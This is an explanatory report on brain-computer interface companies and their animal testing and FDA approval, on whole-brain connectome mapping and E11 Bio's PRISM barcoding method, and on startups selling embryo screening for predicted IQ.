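| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex, on flexible threads | 1,024 | Surgeon opens the skull and a robot inserts the threads | Threads can move, and removal might damage tissue |
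| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | Doctor guides it through a vein in the neck | Blurred signal, clotting risk and difficult removal |
| Precision Layer 7 | On the surface of the cortex | 1,024 | Surgeon slides a thin film through a slit in the skull | Poor at separating individual neurons |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex, on fine metal electrodes | 421 | Surgeon opens the skull | Stiff electrodes can cause scarring |
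| Science Eye | On the retina | None; it uses tiny lights | Eye surgery and gene therapy | Needs a working optic nerve |

The Utah array is the oldest of these designs, and much of the academic research in humans used it. By 2019, researchers had enabled people to control cursors and robotic arms using no more than 256 electrodes. Musk argued that stiff arrays provoke an immune response and that their fixed shape makes it hard to avoid blood vessels.

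Neuralink replaced the needles with polymer threads 4 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The threads are too floppy to push into the brain on their own, so a robot hooks a needle through a loop at the end of each one, pushes the thread in and pulls the needle out. Cameras help the surgeon and robot avoid blood vessels. The 2019 system had up to 3,072 electrodes, three times as many as Neuralink's first human implant.

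The robot could insert 192 electrodes a minute, but it averaged about 30 over 19 operations on rats because surgeons adjusted the positions by hand. About 87% of insertions succeeded. Up to 70% of electrodes recorded spikes, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but the average was about 46%.

Outside researchers saw promise in the design. *The Reconnecting the Hand and Arm with Brain (ReHAB) Commentary* accepted that it could increase the number of electrodes tenfold, and described its ability to reach deeper brain areas as even more attractive. But Kip Ludwig, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reuters that experts still disagreed about whether more electrodes would help patients much. He also noted that other companies planned to use about as many electrodes as Neuralink's first implant had.

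People who left Neuralink founded two rival companies. Benjamin Rapoport, a neurosurgeon and one of Neuralink's founders, left in 2018, partly over safety, and co-founded Precision Neuroscience in 2021. Precision's device is a film that lies on the brain without piercing it and is designed to be removable. In 2023 surgeons began placing it briefly on the brains of patients who were already having brain surgery. Precision says it aims to treat conditions such as stroke and spinal cord injury.

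Max Hodak, Neuralink's first president, founded Science Corporation in 2021. Musk had fired him that March, according to Reuters. Science began with the Science Eye, an implant for blindness. It combined gene therapy, which makes cells in the retina sensitive to light, with a film of tiny lights to activate them. In 2024 Science bought another company's more advanced retinal implant, PRIMA.

Science's biohybrid project is more ambitious. The company grows neurons on a device that rests on the brain's surface, and the neurons are meant to extend fibres into the brain. This might avoid the loss of neurons that makes electrodes hard to scale up, but the added cells would have to survive, escape rejection and connect usefully. By the end of 2023, Science had not tried it in a person.

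Matt Angle started Paradromics in 2015 to develop recording technology from Stanford University. The company aims to restore speech and computer use to people with severe paralysis, but it had not implanted its device in a patient by the end of 2023. Neither Paradromics nor Synchron has founders from Neuralink.

### Synchron reaches patients first

Synchron, which Thomas Oxley and Nicholas Opie founded in Australia in 2012, built an implant that doctors can insert without opening the skull. The implant, called the Stentrode, is a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open. A doctor guides it through the jugular vein to a large vein near the motor cortex, where it expands against the vessel wall. A wire connects it to a transmitter in the chest.

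Doctors in Melbourne first implanted Synchron's Stentrode in a patient in August 2019, more than four years before Neuralink's first human operation. The first trial followed four people with severe paralysis for a year. None had a serious complication from the device, and the veins holding the implants stayed open. A trial of four patients is too small to reveal uncommon complications such as stroke.

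Synchron's first two patients moved the cursor with an eye tracker and used the implant to click, although news reports such as RNZ's *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* (2022) often described the company's users as typing by thought alone. The two patients typed about 14 and 20 correct characters a minute. The system was useful to people who could not use their hands, but clicking required much less information from the brain than steering a cursor does.

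The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Synchron to begin a human trial in 2021, and doctors in New York performed the first US implantation in July 2022. Musk approached Synchron that summer about investing.

### Neuralink's animal tests

Neuralink showed its wireless implant in a pig named Gertrude in August 2020. The electrodes were in the part of her brain that responds to touch, and viewers could watch the signals change as she explored with her snout. In April 2021 the company released a video of Pager, a macaque with an implant on each side of his brain, playing the video game *Pong* without a joystick.

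Paul Nuyujukian, a neural engineer, told Science Friday that academic researchers had been doing this kind of work for decades. A monkey had controlled a cursor through brain electrodes as early as 2002. Neuralink's advance was in the hardware, which had many more electrodes than earlier systems and no wires passing through the skin.

Much of Neuralink's earlier monkey research was done at the University of California, Davis, between 2017 and 2020. UC Davis says Neuralink's researchers did the work in its facilities, while university staff provided veterinary care. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Violations of the Animal Welfare Act at University of California, Davis* (2022), a complaint to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), drew on records of at least 23 monkeys. The committee opposes animal experiments, but it quoted extensively from the laboratories' own notes.

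One monkey vomited repeatedly after surgery in September 2018, and staff killed her three days later. Pathologists found a surgical glue called BioGlue pressing on her brain. The glue was not approved under the research protocol, yet a surgeon used it on another monkey in August 2019. A third monkey had recurring infections around her implant for three months before staff killed her. Her brain contained leftover electrode threads, and part of her cortex was damaged.

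The committee believed that 15 of the 23 monkeys had died. *Musk brain-chip company Neuralink admits to killing 8 monkeys in experiments* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) reported the company's lower count of eight. Neuralink said staff had killed two monkeys at planned dates and six on veterinary advice, four of them for suspected infections, one after a complication with BioGlue and one because connecting hardware came loose. Its figure seems to cover only animals that were supposed to wake up after surgery, which may explain part of the difference. Neuralink denied mistreatment and said the infections led it to develop an implant that lies entirely under the skin.

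In September 2023 Musk wrote that no monkey had died as a result of a Neuralink implant and that the company had put its early implants in monkeys already close to death. Fortune (2023) contrasted this with the committee's count of 12 monkeys that died after receiving implants. Neuralink itself attributed several deaths to infections and hardware, which is also hard to reconcile with Musk's claim. The company did use monkeys with existing health problems, but it said those animals were for operations from which they would never wake.

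Employees later complained about tests at Neuralink's own laboratories. RNZ, republishing a Reuters investigation, reported that the company had killed roughly 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Companies often kill research animals to examine them, so the total does not prove wrongdoing, but the specific mistakes are stronger evidence. In 2021 staff implanted devices of the wrong size in 25 of 60 pigs, then repeated the study with 36 sheep. Workers blamed pressure from Musk to move quickly.

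The USDA's inspector general opened an investigation into Neuralink in 2022. In July 2023 the USDA told lawmakers that a separate inspection of the company's laboratories had found no violations beyond a 2019 incident the company had reported itself. The Physicians Committee disputed that result. FDA inspectors found record-keeping and quality-control problems at Neuralink's California laboratory in June 2023, but none at its Texas laboratory.

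### The FDA refuses, then agrees

Musk predicted at least four times from 2019 onwards that human trials would soon begin, but Neuralink did not apply for permission until early 2022. The FDA refused. Current and former employees told Reuters that the agency had listed dozens of problems, some of them minor. The serious concerns included:

- A failure in the rechargeable lithium battery could send current into brain tissue.
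- The threads could move to other parts of the brain, causing inflammation or breaking blood vessels.
- Surgeons might not be able to remove the implant without damaging the brain.
- The device could overheat.

Neuralink had said publicly that the threads were easy to remove, which several employees considered misleading and unsupported by the animal studies. The company tested dozens more pigs to address the worry that the threads could move. In 2024, some threads did pull back from the brain of its first patient.

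The FDA approved about two-thirds of device trials at the first attempt and 85% after a second review, so a first refusal was often not final. On 25 May 2023 Neuralink announced that it had permission for its first human trial (Sharma and Levy, 2023, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says has FDA approval for study of brain implants*). The FDA confirmed the clearance (Levy, *Elon Musk's brain chip startup wins FDA approval for human trials*). The clearance allowed Neuralink to test the device in people but not to sell it. The company began recruiting paralysed volunteers in September.

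### Money raised by the end of 2023

PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) collects financing announcements and regulatory filings. Its entries up to December 2023 give these totals:

| Company | Rounds, in millions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 27.0 (2017), 39.3 (2019), 205 (2021), 323.2 (2023) | $594.5 million |
| Synchron | 10 (2017), 40 (2021), 75 (2022) | $125 million |
| Paradromics | 7 (2018), 28.2 (2021), 50.1 (2023) | $85.4 million |
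| Precision | 12 (2021), 41 (2023) | $53 million |
| Science | 47.3 (2021) | $47.3 million |

Neuralink had raised almost twice as much as the other four companies together. The real gap may differ because the index covers only part of the funding. For example, it records $66 million for Neuralink by 2019, but the company had already received $158 million by then, including $100 million from Musk. Using the higher figure would bring Neuralink's total to about $686 million. PL Neuro also leaves out an $8.9 million Paradromics financing from 2022 because it might overlap with other rounds.

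The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped finance Blackrock Neurotech and several other implant companies. It also offered help to Neuralink, which declined. Musk had told senior managers that NIH funding would bring unwanted public oversight and bureaucracy, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

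## 2020–2026: Mapping whole brains, and E11 Bio's attempt to make it cheaper

Universities, charities and government agencies paid for most of the brain maps of the 2020s, and Google supplied much of the software. The largest complete maps are of fruit flies. E11 Bio, a nonprofit in Alameda, California, wants to map a mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, for a hundredth of the usual cost estimate.

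### The maps from 2020 to 2026

Researchers spent more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s tracing the 302 neurons of a roundworm, according to Balwit's 2025 Asimov Press article *Barcoding Brains*. Better microscopes and software later made much larger maps possible.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Main makers | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly "hemibrain" | 2020 | About 25,000 | About 20 million | Janelia, Google | Howard Hughes Medical Institute |
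| Whole female fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 | Over 50 million | Princeton-led consortium | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and others |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million | Harvard, Google | NIH and others |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (MICrONS) | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 500 million | Allen Institute, Baylor, Princeton | IARPA, a US intelligence research agency |
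| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | Janelia, Cambridge laboratories, Google | Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome, UK Medical Research Council |

Teams count synapses by different rules, so that column allows only rough comparisons.

Janelia, a research campus in Virginia run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, produced the hemibrain, a map of a large part of the centre of a female fly's brain. Four years later the FlyWire consortium finished mapping a whole fly brain. Sven Dorkenwald, then a doctoral student at Princeton, led the work with professors Sebastian Seung and Mala Murthy, according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025). Balwit puts the cost at more than $40 million, or nearly $300 a neuron. Several groups have since built simulations based on the FlyWire map.

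Jeff Lichtman's Harvard laboratory and Google mapped a fragment of human brain that surgeons had removed during an operation for epilepsy. The fragment is less than a millionth of a whole brain.

The MICrONS team had also recorded the activity of neurons in its cubic millimetre while the mouse was alive, as de Miguel (2025) reported in *Mouse brain structure and function shown on high-resolution map*. Modellers seldom have both structural and activity data from one animal.

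The male fly map appeared in September 2026. It includes the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are absent from females or differ in form, but they make so many connections that 12% of the male's neurons are wired differently, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

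*World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, calls the map the first connectome of a full central nervous system. That claim is doubtful. Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly’s 160,000 neurons* reports that laboratories at Harvard Medical School, Boston Children's Hospital and Princeton published their own map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons, in June 2026. The team found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). An emulation based on the brain alone would leave those circuits out.

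### Why people still check the tracing

All five maps come from electron microscopes. The male fly team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces. A microscope scanned the surface of each piece, an ion beam shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair, and the microscope scanned the new surface. Seven microscopes repeated this process for a year. MICrONS used the more common method, which is to cut the tissue into thin sections before scanning it. That is faster, but a lost or torn section leaves a gap in every neuron that crossed it.

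Segmentation software then works out which pixels belong to the same cell. A neural network gives each pair of nearby pixels an affinity, a number for how likely they are to lie inside one neuron. Another program groups pixels with high affinities and separates those with low ones. The images are grey and crowded, and the thinnest fibres are hard to tell apart, so the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a false split) or joins two neurons into one (a false merge), which then appears to have connections that neither neuron has.

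Small error rates add up over long distances. Suppose software had a 99.9% chance of following a fibre correctly from one section to the next. Over 1,000 sections, about 40 micrometres of tissue, its chance of making no mistake would be:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Many fibres run for millimetres, so proofreaders inspect the traced neurons in three dimensions, cut the false merges and join the split pieces. In the MICrONS data they made more than a million edits to finish about 1,500 neurons, or nearly 700 edits per neuron, according to *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025).

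Fly neurons are smaller and easier to map. The male fly map took 44 person-years of labour, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 hours a year.

Balwit says proofreading accounted for about 95% of the cost of the earlier fly map, which would put proofreading at $38 million or more. If that map took about as much labour as the male one, each person-year of proofreading would have cost over $860,000. Therefore, either the 95% includes much more than proofreaders' wages, or it is too high for flies. The case that proofreading dominates the cost is much stronger for mice.

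### The $10 billion mouse

The usual estimate for a mouse comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical charity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives its figures for imaging and proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds the cost of aligning and segmenting the images:

| Step | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million |
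| Aligning and segmenting | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion |
| Total | About $8–22 billion |

Balwit gives the estimate as $10 billion, which is near the bottom of the cost range, and 15 years. Asimov Press says it could take up to 17 years. Payne, who founded E11 Bio, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but in this table its share ranges from about 87% at the bottom of the cost range to more than 95% at the top.

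Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain with 2023 technology would take about 100,000 person-years, and says this must come down. That is nearly three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, more than five times as long as each of the male fly's neurons took.

The imaging estimate is also ambitious because it assumes 20 electron microscopes running day and night for five years and producing about 500 petabytes of data, or 3.2 billion bytes a second. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and a fly brain 0.0175, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Each microscope would have to image over a thousand times as much tissue a year as the male fly team's did. Faster microscopes exist, but nobody has run 20 of them on one brain for five years. Payne adds that keeping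 the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a project would need to compress them as they arrived.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen from $16,500 for the roundworm to roughly $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a whole mouse brain for $10 billion would cost about $140 per neuron, while E11 Bio's target implies about $1.40.

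### E11 Bio and the focused research organization

In 2020, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organizations, which are nonprofit teams, each funded for a fixed number of years to build one scientific tool or dataset. Such a team has a chief executive and full-time engineers, like a startup, but can give its results away because it doesn't need to make a profit. Marblestone and Rodriques intended these organizations for projects too large for a university laboratory and too hard for a company to sell.

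Schmidt Futures (2021), a philanthropic organisation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, backed the idea by launching Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up and supports these teams. E11 Bio was one of its first two teams. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* says E11 Bio was established in 2021, while E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* says it launched in 2022. Payne, E11 Bio's chief executive, had worked on mapping neural circuits in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT.

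Convergent Research lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as E11 Bio's supporters, without giving amounts. Schmidt Futures (2023) and the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin made the largest related commitment that is public, $50 million to Convergent Research, but it was for two new organisations working on drug discovery and disease, not E11 Bio.

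E11 Bio's main aims are cheaper maps of mammalian brains and treatments for brain disorders. Unlike most mapping laboratories, it also has a stated interest in AI safety. Payne and Marblestone have written about how brain maps could help with AI alignment.

In December 2024 Payne predicted that a mouse connectome could be possible in five years at a hundredth of the projected cost. Balwit's article, for which Convergent Research funded the reporting, puts the target at $100 million. E11 Bio hopes to reach that target in a joint effort with other groups, but has not announced that it has raised the money.

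### How PRISM gives each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio calls its method PRISM. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary brain images to a black-and-white map of the London Underground, on which it is hard to tell which line continues where after two cross. Printing each line in its own colour solves the problem.

Fluorescent proteins can colour neurons, but microscopes can tell only a limited number of colours apart. Seven proteins, each present or absent, allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. PRISM uses 18 proteins that look the same under a microscope but carry different short tags, which antibodies can find one at a time. A neuron's barcode is the list of tags it has. Leaving out the neuron with none, the number of possible barcodes is:

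2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

Researchers prepare 18 versions of a harmless virus, each with the gene for one tagged protein, and inject the mixture into a living mouse's brain. Each infected neuron takes in a random selection of the viruses. Over at least three weeks, the neuron makes the proteins, which spread through its cell body and branches. Barcodes made of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, can distinguish more cells, but they don't fill a cell well enough for software to trace its shape.

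The researchers then kill the mouse, preserve its brain and cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick, more than a thousand times thicker than a typical electron-microscopy section. They soak a slice in chemicals that form a gel like the absorbent material in nappies. Heat and detergent loosen the tissue, and water makes the gel swell to five times its size in every direction. A conventional light microscope can't easily distinguish points less than about 200 nanometres apart. Expansion moves points 200 nanometres apart to about a micrometre apart, so the microscope can easily distinguish them.

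The researchers then add antibodies that stick to a few of the tags, photograph the glowing dyes, strip the antibodies off with heat and repeat the staining with a different set. In the pilot, they used 12 rounds of imaging to find all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins. They stained one tag repeatedly so that software could line up the images from different rounds.

The tracing software uses the barcodes twice. First, it combines the usual affinities, based on shape, with a second set based on barcodes. If two fibres touch where the boundary between them is faint, but one has tags 2, 5 and 11 and the other has 3 and 14, the tags are good evidence that the fibres are separate. The software then compares the average barcodes of nearby neuron fragments and joins those that are similar enough. This second step automates some of the proofreading that people do on electron-microscope images, and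 it can also reconnect a neuron across damaged tissue.

### The pilot in mouse hippocampus

E11 Bio and its partners released the full results in October 2025. The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. That volume is 0.01 cubic millimetres, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 146 had at least one tag, and 120 of those had a unique barcode. Most cells that shared a barcode had only one tag, so getting more viruses into each neuron would help make barcodes unique.

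Barcodes improved tracing. With only one colour, the software's average error-free stretch was 4.6% of the longest possible. Adding barcodes to the segmentation raised it to 18% and cut the edits needed to correct the test data from 1,466 to 690. In a smaller test area, joining the broken pieces by barcode raised the error-free stretch from 45% to 61%. Park and colleagues put the overall gain from both steps at eightfold.

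The eightfold gain is for labelled neurons, compared with single-colour images from the same kind of light microscopy. The pilot did not compare PRISM with electron microscopy, the method behind the $10 billion estimate. If the single-colour images were a weak starting point, PRISM's maps could still be worse than the best existing ones.

About half the neurons had no barcode, so the pilot couldn't produce a complete wiring diagram even of its tiny volume. If labelling were random, only about a quarter of the connections would join two barcoded neurons. The software found about 9 million synapses, including many on cells it could not trace. Park and colleagues based their detailed analysis of whole neurons on six that people had proofread back to the cell body.

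A denser map would need another stain that outlines every cell, and researchers would use the barcodes to correct the tracing. Other groups have developed such stains for expanded tissue, and Park and colleagues propose combining them with PRISM.

Repeated barcodes would become more common in larger volumes. From the pilot's results, Park and colleagues calculated that only about half the cells in a group of 5,000 would have a unique barcode. Repeats cause few problems between neurons that never come near each other, but they make it risky to reconnect fibres across wide gaps. The team simulated gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres and found that accuracy fell as the gaps grew. Increasing the number of tags from 18 to 30 would give about a billion combinations, enough in principle for every cell in a mouse brain, though the viruses would also have to reach every cell.

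### How far E11 Bio is from its target

Payne's roadmap relies on savings at every step. Light microscopes would cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, and more efficient software would make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Those savings would reduce the estimate above for the two steps to between $28 million and $110 million. Even in the best case, a $100 million project would have about $70 million left for proofreading, 1% of the lowest current estimate for that step. If proofreading costs fell only eightfold, they would still be almost $900 million.

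Better tracing software may close part of that gap without barcodes. In 2025 Michał Januszewski of Google and colleagues described PATHFINDER, a program that uses the overall shape of neurons to speed up reconstruction. Payne and colleagues would like to combine such methods with PRISM. But if software alone became good enough, laboratories would have less reason to inject viruses and stain tissue a dozen times.

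The timetable is also ambitious. Payne aimed to increase the volume and the variety of barcodes about tenfold each year. Starting from 0.01 cubic millimetres in December 2024, that rate would reach about one cubic millimetre by December 2026 and a whole mouse brain before the end of 2029. E11 Bio's blog lists no dataset larger than the pilot. The organisation has made the pilot's data, code and DNA constructs freely available, and in February 2026 it was advertising for a microscopist to help scale the method to the whole mouse brain (*Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy*, 2026).

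Even if a mouse brain were mapped, mapping a human brain would still be far off, because a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume. At $100 million per mouse brain, a human map would cost around $240 billion. Payne suggests that later mouse maps might cost as little as $10 million, which would reduce the human figure to $24 billion. Using PRISM to copy a person would also require putting viruses throughout their brain before death, because neurons have to make the barcodes while they are alive.

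### BRAIN CONNECTS, Google and smaller maps

The main US public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which NIH launched in 2023 and expected to run for ten years. One of its projects, a Harvard-led centre, received $3.3 million in 2024 to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. That volume is ten times the size of the MICrONS volume and a fiftieth of the whole mouse brain. The centre planned to map the hippocampus and neighbouring areas with an electron-microscopy process that could later handle a whole brain.

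In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants, together worth more than $4 million, as part of its wider cuts at Harvard. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that both supported work on the 10-cubic-millimetre goal. The programme itself continued, and NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invited new proposals, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

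NIH's BRAIN Initiative gave a group of Chicago universities $4.8 million over three years to adapt a faster kind of electron microscope for brain mapping, according to UChicago News' *UChicago part of cross-Chicago university collaboration to map the brain*. Faster imaging would help but wouldn't reduce the amount of proofreading needed.

Google's contribution is mostly software. Its researchers segmented the images for the male fly map, and teams from Janelia and Cambridge then proofread the result. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* mentions continuing work on fish and mice. Janelia has also imaged the nervous system of another female fly.

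Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, has chosen to work on smaller maps. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* described his plan for a service at the University of Vermont. Researchers without their own equipment would request electron-microscope images of small pieces of tissue, from the brain or elsewhere in the body, and compare them. A laboratory could use the service to see how a disease changes a circuit, without waiting for a map of an entire mouse brain.

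## 2024–2026: Embryo screening for IQ goes on sale

In October 2024 The Guardian reported that an American startup, Heliospect Genomics, was already helping couples choose embryos by predicted IQ. The campaign group Hope Not Hate had secretly recorded the company's sales calls. Heliospect's staff quoted up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, said they had worked with more than a dozen couples, and claimed that picking the top embryo of ten would add more than six IQ points on average.

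Two public launches followed in 2025, from Nucleus Genomics in June and Herasight in late July. Genomic Prediction and Orchid had the DNA data to predict IQ but had chosen not to.

### Heliospect and Herasight

Heliospect's chief executive was Michael Christensen, a Danish former financial trader. The company told The Guardian that it was still preparing for launch and that clients with fewer embryos paid about $4,000. It had trained its predictors on UK Biobank data. In its application for the data, the company mentioned predicting complex traits but not embryos or IQ. UK Biobank said the use appeared to meet its conditions.

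Herasight appears to be the same business under a new name. Christensen and Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who defends genetic enhancement, worked at both. Alexander Strudwick Young, a geneticist known for separating genetic effects from family background, also worked with Herasight before its launch. Astral Codex Ten's long account of the launch mentions no investors.

In the essay, Scott Alexander put the full cost of Herasight's service at $53,250, which matches a $50,000 fee plus the $3,250 that Genomic Prediction charged to read the DNA of five embryos. Alexander was a customer of Herasight and Orchid. He wrote the essay after Herasight asked him to cover its research, and he warned that it probably reflected Herasight's view better than its competitors'.

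Herasight says it wants to help parents have healthy, happy and long-lived children. Anomaly's priorities include making eggs or sperm from other cells, which would give parents many more embryos to choose from, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Other people make the connection to AI. Alexander describes a hope among transhumanists that AGI will take a few more decades and that enhanced people will be ready to deal with it. His biggest reservation is that selecting among five or ten embryos is too small a step to matter by then.

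### Nucleus Genomics

Kian Sadeghi founded Nucleus when he was 20, according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025). The company first sold genetic tests to adults. Its investors include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Nucleus has raised about $32 million, according to *Nucleus Genomics*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article.

Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reported that Nucleus Embryo cost $5,999 at launch. Parents also had to pay a laboratory to read the embryos' DNA. Nucleus offers more predictions than its competitors. In May 2026 the radio station WYSU reported that Orchid calculated only health risks and that Herasight added height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Nucleus also covered eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness.

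Sadeghi calls the service preventive medicine in Sky News' *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, though predicting height or eye colour does not prevent disease. Nucleus Genomics claimed in *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026) that it had expanded to more than 160 clinics, but that figure does not show how many parents chose an embryo by IQ.

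### Why scores get weaker between siblings

A score can predict IQ less well among a couple's embryos than among unrelated people, for three main reasons:

- **Home environment.** Parents pass on genes and also create the home. If a variant is common among parents who read to their children, it will predict higher test scores even in children who did not inherit it.
- **Ancestry.** Groups with different ancestry can differ in both variant frequencies and schooling. The score then picks up some of the difference in schooling.
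- **Choice of partner.** People tend to have children with partners of similar ability, so variants that raise ability end up in the same families. One variant then partly stands in for others that the score does not measure.

Within-family validation avoids most of these effects because chance decides which of the parents' variants each sibling inherits. Suppose that, among unrelated people, a score one standard deviation higher goes with an IQ six points higher on average. If the same difference in score between siblings goes with only three points, half of the apparent effect is useless for choosing embryos.

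This loss is separate from the smaller range of scores within a family, which the selection-gain formula already includes through the factor 1/√2, and a company can get either one wrong.

The size of the loss depends on the trait. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study of twins, found that differences between families accounted for much of the prediction of cognitive and educational traits but little of the prediction of height and body mass index. Family income, education and occupation explained most of the between-family part. A company that validates its height score therefore cannot assume that its IQ score will hold up equally well.

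### Herasight's disease scores

Herasight launched with a study of scores for 17 diseases, each built from about 7.3 million variants. The company combined data from UK Biobank, the Finnish project FinnGen and the US Million Veteran Program, among others.

To measure the accuracy of a disease score, geneticists imagine a continuous scale of susceptibility, called liability, and assume that people above some threshold become ill. Herasight's scores for type 2 diabetes, prostate cancer, high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease each explained more than 15% of the variation in liability.

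Few diseases are common enough for a simple comparison of healthy and ill siblings, so Herasight used a method developed by Young. It estimates the parents' scores from their children's DNA, then tests whether a child's own score improves the prediction. All but one of the 17 scores, the one for osteoporosis, predicted about as well within families as in the population.

The benefit depends heavily on the family. Herasight estimates that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos could lower a child's lifetime risk from 50% to between 30% and 40%. For couples with no family history who choose among five embryos, it estimates a relative reduction of 47% with European ancestry and 29% with African ancestry.

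Herasight also combines its disease scores into a longevity index and says most couples would gain one to four years of healthy life. Alexander tried it on a set of twenty embryos, and the top one had a predicted gain of 1.66 years.

### The IQ paper

Herasight published its IQ evidence in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, first as a preprint and later in a journal. It trained the predictor mainly on UK Biobank data from about 182,000 people who had taken a test of 13 verbal and numerical questions. It added results from other cognitive tests and from studies of genetically related traits. It left out years of schooling, which such scores often include, because the genetic signal for schooling is much weaker between siblings.

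The researchers then tested the score on siblings they had kept out of the training data:

| | UK Biobank | ABCD, a US study of children |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling pairs | 4,642 | 736 |
| Correlation with test score in the population | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| Effect between siblings, on the same scale | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Share of effect remaining between siblings | 88% | 96% |

The score explained 16.4% of the variation in UK Biobank (0.406 squared), compared with about 11% at best for earlier scores. The American result is useful because those families were not part of the UK project, but the sample is small. Within its margin of error, the score could lose about 30% of its predictive power between siblings, or none.

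The score predicted less well in Americans of other ancestries. Its effect in Hispanic children was 89% of its effect in children of European ancestry, compared with 66% in African American children and 59% in East Asian children. The figure for South Asian children was 88%, but it is unreliable because there were only 42 of them. The share of variation explained falls faster because it depends on the square of the effect, so for African American children it would be about 44% of the European figure.

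The paper also looked for harmful side effects, because higher IQ has known genetic links to autism and anorexia. Among the American children, those with higher scores had slightly fewer autistic traits, fewer psychotic-like symptoms and fewer symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This is somewhat reassuring, but the children were nine or ten years old, and anorexia and psychosis usually begin later. Among adult siblings in UK Biobank, the sibling with the higher score tended to have more education and income but was not detectably happier.

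Herasight kept the details of how it calculates its score secret because it sells the score. All three reviewers first asked for the full details, and one recommended rejection when the company refused. The editors published the paper anyway and acknowledged that nobody could independently check the predictor's accuracy. Herasight did repeat its analysis with a weaker score built from published results, which also remained predictive when comparing siblings. That supports the company's testing method, but outsiders still can't verify the 16% figure for the score it sells.

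### Rebuilding an embryo's genome from a routine test

Clinics usually lacked the detailed embryo DNA data that these scores need. Only two American providers could supply it when Herasight announced *ImputePGTA*, a method that works from an ordinary chromosome test.

Modern chromosome tests only need to estimate how much DNA comes from each chromosome, so they read at most one position in 250 (a coverage of about 0.002 to 0.004). Whole-genome sequencing at the usual 30-fold coverage collects at least 7,500 times as much data.

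ImputePGTA fills the gaps from the parents, whose DNA is easy to get from blood or saliva:

1. A laboratory sequences both parents. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome, and software works out which variants lie together on the same copy. This step is called phasing, and it works better with machines that read long stretches of DNA.
2. An egg or sperm carries a mixture of the parent's two copies, switching from one to the other at a few dozen places across the genome. The software compares the embryo's scattered readings with the parents' copies to find the likely switches.
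3. Between two switches, the embryo must have inherited one continuous block. The software copies the whole block from the parent's sequence.
4. Herasight calculates polygenic scores from the completed genome and includes the remaining uncertainty.

A simplified example shows why so few readings are enough. Suppose one of the mother's two copies of a chromosome has an A at some position, the other has a G, and the father has only A. If the embryo's test reads a G there, the embryo probably inherited the mother's copy with the G at that point. A few more such readings nearby will identify an inherited block millions of letters long.

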